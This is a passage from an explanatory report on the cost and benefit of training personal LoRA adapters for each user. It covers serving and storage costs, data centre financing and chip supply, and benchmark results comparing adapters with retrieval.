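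Tests also usually assume that some adapters are much more popular than others, which is realistic for business uses. Kliukovkin cites a production service with over a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received more than 70% of requests. Such a service can keep its most popular adapters on the chip. A personal adapter has only one user, so the provider would have to load it at the start of nearly every conversation. Loading the example's adapter would take 16 milliseconds from main memory, at an assumed 25 gigabytes per second, or 0.4 seconds from network storage, at one gigabyte per second, which is still a tolerable wait before a first answer.

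Users with different adapters can't share a cache, even for identical text, which adds a less obvious cost. With a shared model, a provider can process the general instructions at the start of every conversation once for everybody. An adapter changes the keys and values stored in the cache, so the model has to process the instructions again for each person. If the instructions are 10,000 tokens long and the heavy user starts five conversations a day, this costs about $4 a year on the example model, ten times as much as applying the adapter.

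It also delays the first word of the answer. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes this problem for adapters that take effect after a long text. Its solution, activated LoRA, leaves the model unchanged until a chosen point in the text, so the text before that point can use the shared cache. But developers must train adapters specially for this, and the main serving programs don't yet support it.

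Other designs make the adapters smaller. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) splits each one into a common part, which stays on the chip, and a small individual part. At rank 1, the individual part took up 0.85 megabytes, and across three models the method kept an average of 80 to 95% of the performance of full-size adapters. The tests used different tasks, such as mathematics and programming, and individual users may have more or less in common than those tasks do. *PLoRA* (2026) instead proposes new hardware, a shared pool of memory with simple processors beside it. With 1,000 adapters on one H100, its delay per token averaged less than a sixth of S-LoRA's.

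### A billion adapters in storage

A personal adapter is small compared with a long written memory. The example's adapter takes up 0.4 gigabytes on the chip, as much as the cache for about 1,300 tokens, while a 20,000-token memory takes up 6.6 gigabytes. If every user also has a 2,000-token conversation open, eight H100s have room for about 470 users with adapters but only 69 with memories that long. An adapter that could replace the long memory would therefore save the provider money on every answer.

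The comparison is different when the user is away, because the memory shrinks to 80 kilobytes of text and the adapter stays the same size. For a billion users:

- Storage: 1 billion × 0.414 GB = 414 million GB, or about 400 petabytes
- Price at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte: about $8 million a month

That is less than a cent per user per month, or about 10 cents a year. Keeping three copies for safety would cost about 30 cents a year. One copy for every user would cost $100 million a year in total, which is 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. A billion full copies of the model would cost $2.8 billion a month.

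Moving the adapters is manageable too. If each of the billion users started five conversations a day, the provider would have to move an average of 24 terabytes per second across all its data centres, which is less than eight H100s can together read from their own memory.

The adapter assumed in the example is typical. In a sample of 7,051 public adapters for seven models, Kliukovkin found a median rank of 16, and three quarters covered all seven matrices in each layer, as the example adapter does. Their owners usually stored them at four bytes per weight, which makes the files twice as large as they would be at two bytes.

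### What mixture-of-experts models change

These figures are for a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert has its own matrices, so an adapter that covers them all needs a separate A and B for each. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, compared the sizes at rank 64:

| Model | Size of the model | Size of one adapter | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, dense | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
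| Mixtral 8x7B, 8 experts | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, 128 experts | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The adapter for the small Qwen model is a tenth the size of the model. When adapters don't fit on the chips, requests wait for space. In a test with 256 adapters for Mixtral and little room for them, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token. The batches also became smaller, which raises the cost of every token.

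InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate chips. The model's chips send intermediate results to the adapter chips, continue with the shared part of the calculation, and add the adapters' results when they come back. Under strict limits on delay, it handled three times as many requests on average as S-LoRA. Only three of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's survey were tested on mixture-of-experts models, although most of the largest open models now use that design.

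Mixture-of-experts models also need more users to share the weights efficiently. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so in a batch of 100 users, each expert processes fewer than two tokens on average. The batch would need 5,600 users for each expert to average 100 tokens. Giving one user a private copy makes even less sense with this model, because at one byte per weight it would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

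Loading is also slow, because an adapter with matrices for hundreds of experts consists of thousands of small pieces. *MinT* found that the number of pieces slowed loading more than their total size did. Packing the pieces together made loading more than eight times faster.

### Choosing a method when chips are scarce

Users who fine-tune a model compete for the same chips as users who put examples in its context window. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) models what users would choose if each user's demand slowed the service for everyone else.

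They reduce personalization to estimating d unknown numbers that describe a user's task. Pretraining has prepared the model for r of these. Examples in the context can improve only those r estimates, while fine-tuning can improve all d but does badly with few or noisy examples. With N examples, the errors are roughly:

error with context = 2 × s × r ÷ (N + 2 × s ÷ z) + (d − r) × t

error with fine-tuning = 2 × s × d ÷ N

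Here, s is the noise in the examples, z is the model's initial error on each number it is prepared for, and t is its error on each of the others. Suppose d is 100, r is 90, s and t are 1, and z is 2. With two examples, the error is 70 with context and 100 with fine-tuning. With 100 examples, it is 11.8 with context and 2 with fine-tuning. The error with context never falls below 10, however many examples the user adds.

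Each user picks the method and the number of examples that minimize this total:

total cost = error + N × computing per example × (price + cost of waiting)

Fine-tuning needs more computing per example than using context, and waits get longer as total demand grows. In the theoretical model, all users fine-tune when few people are using the service and use context when it is crowded. In between, some users choose each method, in the proportion that makes the two equally attractive.

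If fine-tuning needs more computing per example, congestion can get worse at first, because users cut the number of examples by less than the computing per example rises. They switch from fine-tuning to context only when the difference in computing is large enough. Pretraining that gives the model more precise knowledge of familiar tasks always reduces congestion, but pretraining that prepares it for a wider range of tasks can increase congestion by making personalization more worthwhile.

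The advice to platforms is to control congestion through the price of computing and to offer both methods. In the model, adding fine-tuning never lowers a platform's maximum profit, because users who choose it buy more computing. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of 21 large AI companies offering both rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service goes against this trend. The model includes only one platform and leaves out the fixed cost of running a second service, such as keeping old models available for customers who fine-tuned them.

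It also treats each example as a one-time cost, which doesn't describe a personal assistant well. An assistant rereads its memory in every conversation, which costs more over a year than training on 100 paraphrases of that memory. If that training worked reliably, crowded chips would be a reason to fine-tune, the opposite of the model's prediction. The experimental support is also limited, since the team tested the error formulas on a 22-million-parameter model that solved regression problems.

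### A small model on the user's own device

A phone can't batch requests from many users, but its owner has already paid for the chip, which is idle most of the time. Memory is the tighter limit. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) describes a method meant to keep training within about one gigabyte. Like QLoRA, the method stores the fixed weights in 4 bits each. It also keeps only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) used similar methods to train small models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on ordinary phones.

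Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained complete personal adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model had already been trained on a server to rate product reviews, using data from many people. The phone then trained a rank-8 adapter on one person's reviews in three passes.

| Reviews | Time on battery | Battery used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
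| 405 | 1.7 hours | 47% | Finished |
| 550 | 3.1 hours | 80% | Finished |
| 987 | 3.6 hours | 93% | Phone shut down just over halfway |

Training took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, so a full charge was enough for 1.3 million tokens. At these rates, one pass over the heavy user's 20,000 tokens a day would take under four minutes and about 1.5% of a charge. A year's text would take 23 hours and nearly six charges, and the electricity would cost a cent or two.

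The adapters were as good as ones trained on a server. In a separate test, where the model tagged films for 100 users, the two kinds differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Increasing the size of the model is harder. The phone has 12 gigabytes of memory, but its operating system stopped any app that used more than about six. A model with 8 billion parameters could train only on texts of up to 256 tokens, and nearly all the reviews were longer. The 3-billion-parameter model has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the example model, so a user would trade a much more capable shared model for a personal one.

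Heat also slowed the phone to about half its initial speed. Most of the slowdown came within minutes, and taking breaks only made the whole job longer. Better software helped more. Apple's machine-learning library contained an unused fast routine for the backward pass, which gave wrong results. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, cutting the training time by a third, and Apple's library now includes the repair. Nine of the ten other software packages they examined had no such routine, because their developers had built them mainly for running models.

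The iPhone also allowed this training only while the app was open and the screen was on. Phones already sort photos and back up data while they charge overnight. If the operating system let them train then too, training wouldn't drain the battery.

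## What gigawatt data centres make possible

Phones can train only small models, so a provider that wanted the example model to learn from every user would have to train it in data centres. The largest of these now have about a gigawatt of power for their chips, more than the 800 or so megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Developers build them to do larger training runs and serve more customers, but they could also use the same chips to train models on individual users.

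### The price of a gigawatt

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the US costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The gigawatt refers to the computing equipment alone, and cooling and power conversion add another 14%. Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Nvidia's GB200 servers, that they draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then:

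- Average power: 1 million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 = 810,000 kilowatts
- Energy in a year: 810,000 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours
- Cost: 7.1 billion × $0.0834 = about $590 million

To add the $38 billion to this, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly charge covering wear and the cost of capital. Each dollar spent on servers and networks adds 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents because buildings last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. A gigawatt would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven, whereas doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion.

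Some published figures for "a gigawatt" refer to server power and others to total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives an earlier estimate as $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because some of the facility's power never reaches a server.

### The world's chips and who uses them

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the chips' peak speed, or about 900,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt is $1.10 per H100-equivalent hour, a little over half the $2 rent assumed for the example model. The cost is probably lower at a new site, because OpenAI's chips included older ones, which do less work per watt than the GB200.

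Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and between 12 and 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the rest were waiting to be installed. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was more computing power than OpenAI had nine months earlier.

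Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers used for research, training and customers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
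| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips in operation. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show, and Google rents chips to outside customers.

The largest single sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost and power of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. In March 2025, the leading site was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion, and which needed 300 megawatts of power. By November 2026, the Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic had reached 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI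 data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). From Colossus to New Carlisle, the power of the largest site grew slightly faster than a doubling every year. Epoch AI expects a Google site with the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips in October 2027 and a Meta site with the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028.

### Who builds, who lends and who bears the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and mostly sign contracts to use it. Rijo reported that by its amended share filing in November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud accounts for about $121 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX through 2029 and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will set up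 solely for Anthropic. Forlini's total of up to $567 billion is lower because she worked from the first version of the filing, which did not yet give the full sum.

The contracts run for one to 20 years. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, $895 billion would last more than 22 years. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, the same sum would pay for about 10 gigawatts for ten years, or somewhat less after suppliers' profits.

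A supplier has to buy the chips and put up the buildings years before it has collected the rent, so somebody must lend the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion. The arrangement for the chips works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds of the investment firm Apollo.
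3. The company draws the money in about 16 stages, buys the systems as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. Broadcom covers what is still missing on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

The buildings have separate loans. At five sites, developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts for computing. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and provides the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the investors' losses. At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in return.

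| Debt | Amount | Interest | Who steps in after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU systems, A1 | $6 billion | US government rate plus 1 point | Broadcom |
| TPU systems, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| TPU systems, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Nobody |
| Lake Mariner buildings | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google |

The B investors get their money back last, so they bear the most risk. If the A2 investors had demanded the B investors' rate, interest would have cost $660 million more in the first full year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, because the A2 investors also get paid first when the systems are sold.

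Broadcom and Google take on this risk because they earn money from every TPU system that goes into use. Their guarantees also make the loans look safer than Anthropic's short history would justify. But Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, when used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would suffer. The guarantors would therefore owe the most when they had little money to spare. If one customer defaulted in a strong market, the loss would be much easier to absorb because another developer would take the chips.

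Anthropic takes a different risk, since it owes the rent even if its customers leave. It also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply it with computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first.

### One very large run

At the example's 40% utilization, a one-gigawatt data centre with the equivalent of 900,000 H100s performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It could complete Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 16 days, compared with almost five months for 100,000 H100s.

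| Run | Training FLOP | At 40% utilization | At 15% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 days | 44 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 31 days | 82 days |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 160 days | 440 days |

A gigawatt data centre could therefore complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's within half a year, if it used its chips efficiently. At 15% utilization, the run would take well over a year, and the model might be outdated by the time it was released. The first row is only a unit of comparison, because nobody could spread such a small model across so many chips.

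Developers use most of their capacity for things other than final training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and pointed out that larger sites allow more experiments as well as larger final runs. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If it had kept its 1.9 gigawatts for a year and used a tenth of the research half for final runs, as its 2024 spending suggests, those runs would have totalled about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. So it takes nearly two gigawatts to support one such model a year, although the final run alone would use one gigawatt for only a month.

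Deutsche Bank's research institute assumed that training a model with general human-level ability would take 10³⁰ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as GPT-6 Astra. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the bank's report, the institute estimated that finishing this run in four months would take 7.8 million of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power, with hardware costing about $900 billion. If costs keep falling as they have, by 2030 the hardware would cost about $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion.

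The bank's figures are consistent with others. $900 billion for 26 gigawatts is $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion. The $20 billion is a tenth of the hardware's price, which is reasonable for four months' use of equipment that lasts a little over three years. It is also what the largest runs would cost in spring 2030 if their cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million. But each chip would have to sustain about 12 times the H100's peak speed, which probably requires a shorter number format than the example uses. The 10³⁰ FLOP is also an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute such a model would take, or whether more compute would be enough.

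### A billion small ones

Suppose instead that a provider trains the example model once a year on the conversations of each of a billion users, all as active as the heavy user:

- Text: 1 billion × 7.3 million = 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens
- Compute: 6 × 70 billion × 7.3 × 10¹⁵ = 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- One H100 in a year: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds = 1.25 × 10²² FLOP
- Chips: 3.1 × 10²⁷ ÷ 1.25 × 10²² = about 250,000

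This is about 490 times the compute of the model's pretraining and six times that of Grok 4. Running 250,000 H100s all year would be enough, and they would draw roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. OpenAI had seven times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a shortage of chips can't explain why the large providers don't already do this.

One pass is rarely enough for a model to learn a text, however, and the requirements multiply:

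| Yearly training for a billion users | H100s running all year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over all conversations | 250,000 | 0.27 GW |
| One pass at 10% utilization | 1 million | 1.1 GW |
| One pass, model with 104 billion active parameters | 370,000 | 0.41 GW |
| Ten passes | 2.5 million | 2.7 GW |
| Ten paraphrases of all conversations | 5.7 million | 6.4 GW |
| Ten passes, 104 billion active parameters, 10% utilization | 15 million | 16 GW |

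The last case would have needed roughly all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. It combines three unfavourable assumptions, none of them extreme. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and many experiments on factual learning used more than ten passes.

Other assumptions in the table are too pessimistic. Most people use an assistant far less than the heavy user, and if the average were 2,000 tokens a day, every figure would fall by nine tenths. Training only adapters saves another third. A provider could also train on a 20,000-token memory of each user instead of the conversations. Training on a hundred paraphrases of each memory would take 160,000 H100s if the provider did it once a year, or enough H100s to draw about two gigawatts if it did it every month.

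Utilization depends on how the provider organizes the work. Training an adapter on one day of the heavy user's text takes about 14 seconds on one chip, or less than two seconds on a server with eight. Loading the 140-gigabyte model for each user would take longer than the training. If the server keeps the model loaded and changes only the adapter and its training data, it loads about 3 gigabytes per user, which takes little more than a tenth of a second at the 25 gigabytes per second assumed for adapters, so the chips could stay busy most of the time.

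Personal training also doesn't need a gigawatt in one place. The chips in a frontier run need very fast connections because they have to combine their results after every batch of text. Training for one user doesn't depend on training for another, so a provider could spread it over many small sites, use older chips, or run it when customer demand is low. If half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 served customers and stood idle 30% of the time on average, the idle hours would have been enough for one training pass for each of a billion heavy users.

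So the new giant sites matter mainly for frontier runs. They help personal training indirectly, by adding chips and freeing older ones for less urgent work.

### Bottlenecks that money doesn't quickly remove

**Power.** The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but some transformers take up to three years to arrive, according to Deutsche Bank. A developer is unlikely to meet that schedule unless it has ordered the equipment in advance or taken over a site with a grid connection. One reason Anthropic's expansion uses several developers is that they already had sites with grid connections and permits, which a company with only money and land would have to wait for.

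**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, which requires specialized packaging lines. Epoch AI reports that memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips by spring 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Only three companies supply this memory, and a shortage lets them raise prices, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

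Memory also limits how many people a provider can serve at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at the same time on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If a billion people each wanted a frontier agent that worked all day, providers would run out of memory long before they ran out of processing power.

A run that needs several gigawatts may have to use more than one site. A model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train at 20 tokens per parameter, produces about 4 terabytes of corrections per batch at two bytes per weight. A gigawatt of chips would finish a batch of 16 million tokens, like Meta's, in just over half a second. If the chips were split between two cities, the connection would have to carry more than 7 terabytes per second in each direction to keep up. Larger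 batches and less frequent exchanges reduce the required data rate, but the model may not learn as well. Companies are working on the problem. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each of which includes several campuses.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 130 trillion tokens of text, nearly nine times as many as the example model. Deutsche Bank expects high-quality public text to run out between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic text can fill part of the gap, but someone has to check it, and generating it takes more chips. Even with enough text, the loss would fall only from 1.864 to 1.848 under the scaling law used earlier.

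**Customers.** Chips that are training a model can't answer customers' requests at the same time. A company that runs short can rent more immediately, but at a higher price. Anthropic didn't disclose how much extra it paid for its short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. If those chips cost twice as much as chips under multi-year contracts, they took half of its compute bill but provided only about a third of its computing. Buying the same amount of computing under long contracts would then have saved $2.5 billion, several times its operating loss for the quarter.

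Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 provided as much computing power as Colossus 1, Anthropic would pay about $2.85 per H100-equivalent hour, more than twice the estimated cost of owning the hardware. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

A long contract avoids the premium, but it commits the company to chips it may not need. This is the choice behind Anthropic's $895 billion. When chips are scarce, the real price of personal training is what customers would pay for the same chips. For a provider using 250,000 H100s, that is $7.7 billion a year at $3.53 per chip-hour.

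### Whether the spending can continue

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown by about 23%. Epoch AI fitted both trends to the companies' quarterly reports up to early 2026 and found that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on where the fit begins. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by then, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

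In the twelve months to March 2026, Amazon's cash from operations rose by 30% to $148.5 billion, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Jefferies expected spending by the large US cloud companies to take 92% of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023.

Companies that cross this line can still be profitable, as all five were, because they pay for a data centre at once but deduct its cost from profits over several years. However, they need outside money to keep increasing their spending. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports. FactSet (2026) describes a general move towards debt, new shares and leases.

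Epoch AI argues from the Anthropic loans that financing is not the immediate limit. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for the expansion Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. They put $4.5 billion of that into the B loans, which no larger company guarantees. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so lenders should be willing to lend more. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone intend the TPU deal to start a programme for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

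This is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because $50 billion is less than 6% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. At Epoch AI's price, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion. Lenders who accept the risk of one such deal may hesitate once they hold many that depend on the same few customers. Broadcom also guaranteed most of the money in the first deal, and it can't guarantee an unlimited amount.

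Epoch AI is also much less optimistic about the longer term. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by increasing their share of the world's chips, which was probably 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the industry as a whole, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

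Financial forecasters don't assume anything like it. Figures collected by Vanguard show spending by the large cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on AI, including data centres and power, will total about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 200 gigawatts, though some of the money will have to go towards replacing worn-out or outdated chips.

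A levelling-off in spending would affect frontier runs much more than personal training. If spending stays flat and a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the computing power bought each year grows by only 49%, while the compute used in the largest runs has been growing fivefold a year. Developers could keep up that pace for a while by giving final runs a larger share of their chips, but they would have to take those chips from experiments or customers. $1.1 trillion would still buy up to 29 gigawatts a year, and ten training passes for each of a billion heavy users would take less than a tenth of that.

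## Do people get better answers from a model that has learned from them?

Training a model on its users' conversations may not improve its answers. That is a better reason to hesitate than a shortage of chips, since by the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough to train on the conversations of a billion users. Researchers have mostly tested whether training helps on tasks where the right answer depends on the person. They give a model someone's past texts or choices, either by training an adapter on them or by putting them in the context window, and check how well it predicts the next one. For comparison, they also test the model without this history.

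### Adapters compared with retrieval

Many of these studies use LaMP, a benchmark with two kinds of task. In one kind, the model chooses an answer, such as which of two papers a researcher would cite, which tag a user would give a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In the other, it writes a headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a paraphrase of a tweet. The written answers are scored by their word overlap with what the person wrote.

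Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested both methods on FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. For retrieval, a program put four items from the person's history into the context window. For training, each person got a LoRA adapter, which went through their history 50 times. The table shows the best result for each method:

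| Task | Neither | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation, accuracy | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Tagging a film, accuracy | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Rating a product, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Email subjects, word overlap | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
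| Tweets, word overlap | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

On average, adapters improved on the unpersonalized model by 1.07%, retrieval by 14.92% and the two together by 15.98%. These are relative gains, so the rise from 35.9% to 43.0% on films counts as a 20% gain.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to adapters. The citation histories contain only titles and abstracts, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters for that task to write an abstract for a given title, which has little to do with choosing between two papers. The adapters also covered only attention matrices, which Thinking Machines later found to be a weaker choice. Retrieval, meanwhile, used a system that picked the most suitable search method for each question. With plain keyword search, its average gain is only about 8%, still far more than the adapters achieved.

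Lack of data probably held the adapters back too. The average history ranged from 16 tweets to 205 news articles. Adapters were more likely to help people with long histories, while retrieval was less likely to, presumably because the right items became harder to find. Paper titles were an exception. Researchers with long histories tend to be senior, and colleagues may have written many of the papers that carry their names, so the extra data may not show how the researchers themselves work.

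Adapters helped most with writing email subject lines, where they improved results by 2.4%. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails came from a private collection, whereas FlanT5 had probably seen much of the other material in pretraining. If they are right, results on most LaMP tasks understate what an adapter could learn from private conversations.

### One adapter per user, with more history

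Adapters did much better in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each task with other people's data, then trained adapters for the 100 users with the longest histories. Averaged over seven tasks, which included sorting news articles but not emails, the relative gains were 9.4% for adapters alone, 7.8% for retrieving four items, and 11.3% for both.

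Retrieval did better than adapters on five of the seven tasks. Adapters had a higher average mainly because they cut the error in predicted product ratings by a fifth, while retrieval slightly increased it.

Some of these differences are tiny. Of the 123 questions in the citation test, the model got 81 right without personalization, 84 with adapters and 85 with retrieval. It got 93 right with a profile, which is a summary of the user's history written by another model, and 98 with the profile, an adapter and one retrieved item together. The profile resembles the summaries that assistants such as ChatGPT already keep.

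Longer histories can't fully explain why adapters did better here than in Salemi and Zamani's tests. Film tagging had the largest gain, although its histories averaged only 56 items, compared with 87 in their tests. Training the model on the task beforehand probably mattered a lot, because each adapter then had to learn only how one person differed from everyone else. If so, personal training works best on top of training with other people's data.

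Tan and colleagues also tested histories that had little to do with the question, keeping only the 100 items least similar to it. On citations, retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the unpersonalized model, while the adapters stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a general tendency from the whole history, so it doesn't need a past item that resembles the current question. Retrieval remained better on tweets.

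Adapters may have the clearest advantage where two people can answer the same question differently and both be right. In *PEFT-U*, Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from such tasks and found that training for each user worked better than prompting. A more capable general model doesn't solve this problem, because predicting a person's answer still requires information about that person.

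### Has the ranking changed with stronger models?

FlanT5 and Llama 2 are old and small. A current model makes better use of examples in its context window, which should favour retrieval, but it may also learn more from training on a short history. In the 2026 comparison by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, separately trained adapters did slightly better than the full history in the context window. That reverses Salemi and Zamani's ranking, but the full history is a weaker baseline than a few well-chosen items, and the model again had only 7 billion parameters.

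Much of the newer work doesn't address this question. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-9B, a much better model than FlanT5, but keeps the model's weights fixed and compares its own method with eight others based on retrieval. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) tests reasoning models on LaMP, with and without retrieved history. On the citation task, the reasoning models wrote about 350 to 730 tokens per answer, while ordinary models wrote three or four, so reasoning about a user's preferences can cost far more than looking them up. The ranking for frontier models is still unknown.

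LaMP also scores a model on how well it predicts what a person wrote, which is narrower than how well it serves them. If someone writes dull headlines, dull headlines score best, even though people often go to an assistant for something better than they would have written themselves.

### A night's training compared with repeated summaries

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, come closer to how people use an assistant. They propose that a model keep the day's conversations in its context window, train on them overnight and start the next morning with an empty window. The training has three steps:

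1. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversations three times and lists the facts worth remembering, about 900 in all.
2. For each fact, it writes 20 short conversations of the kind the user might have later, such as a question about where the project limits its request rate, followed by the answer.
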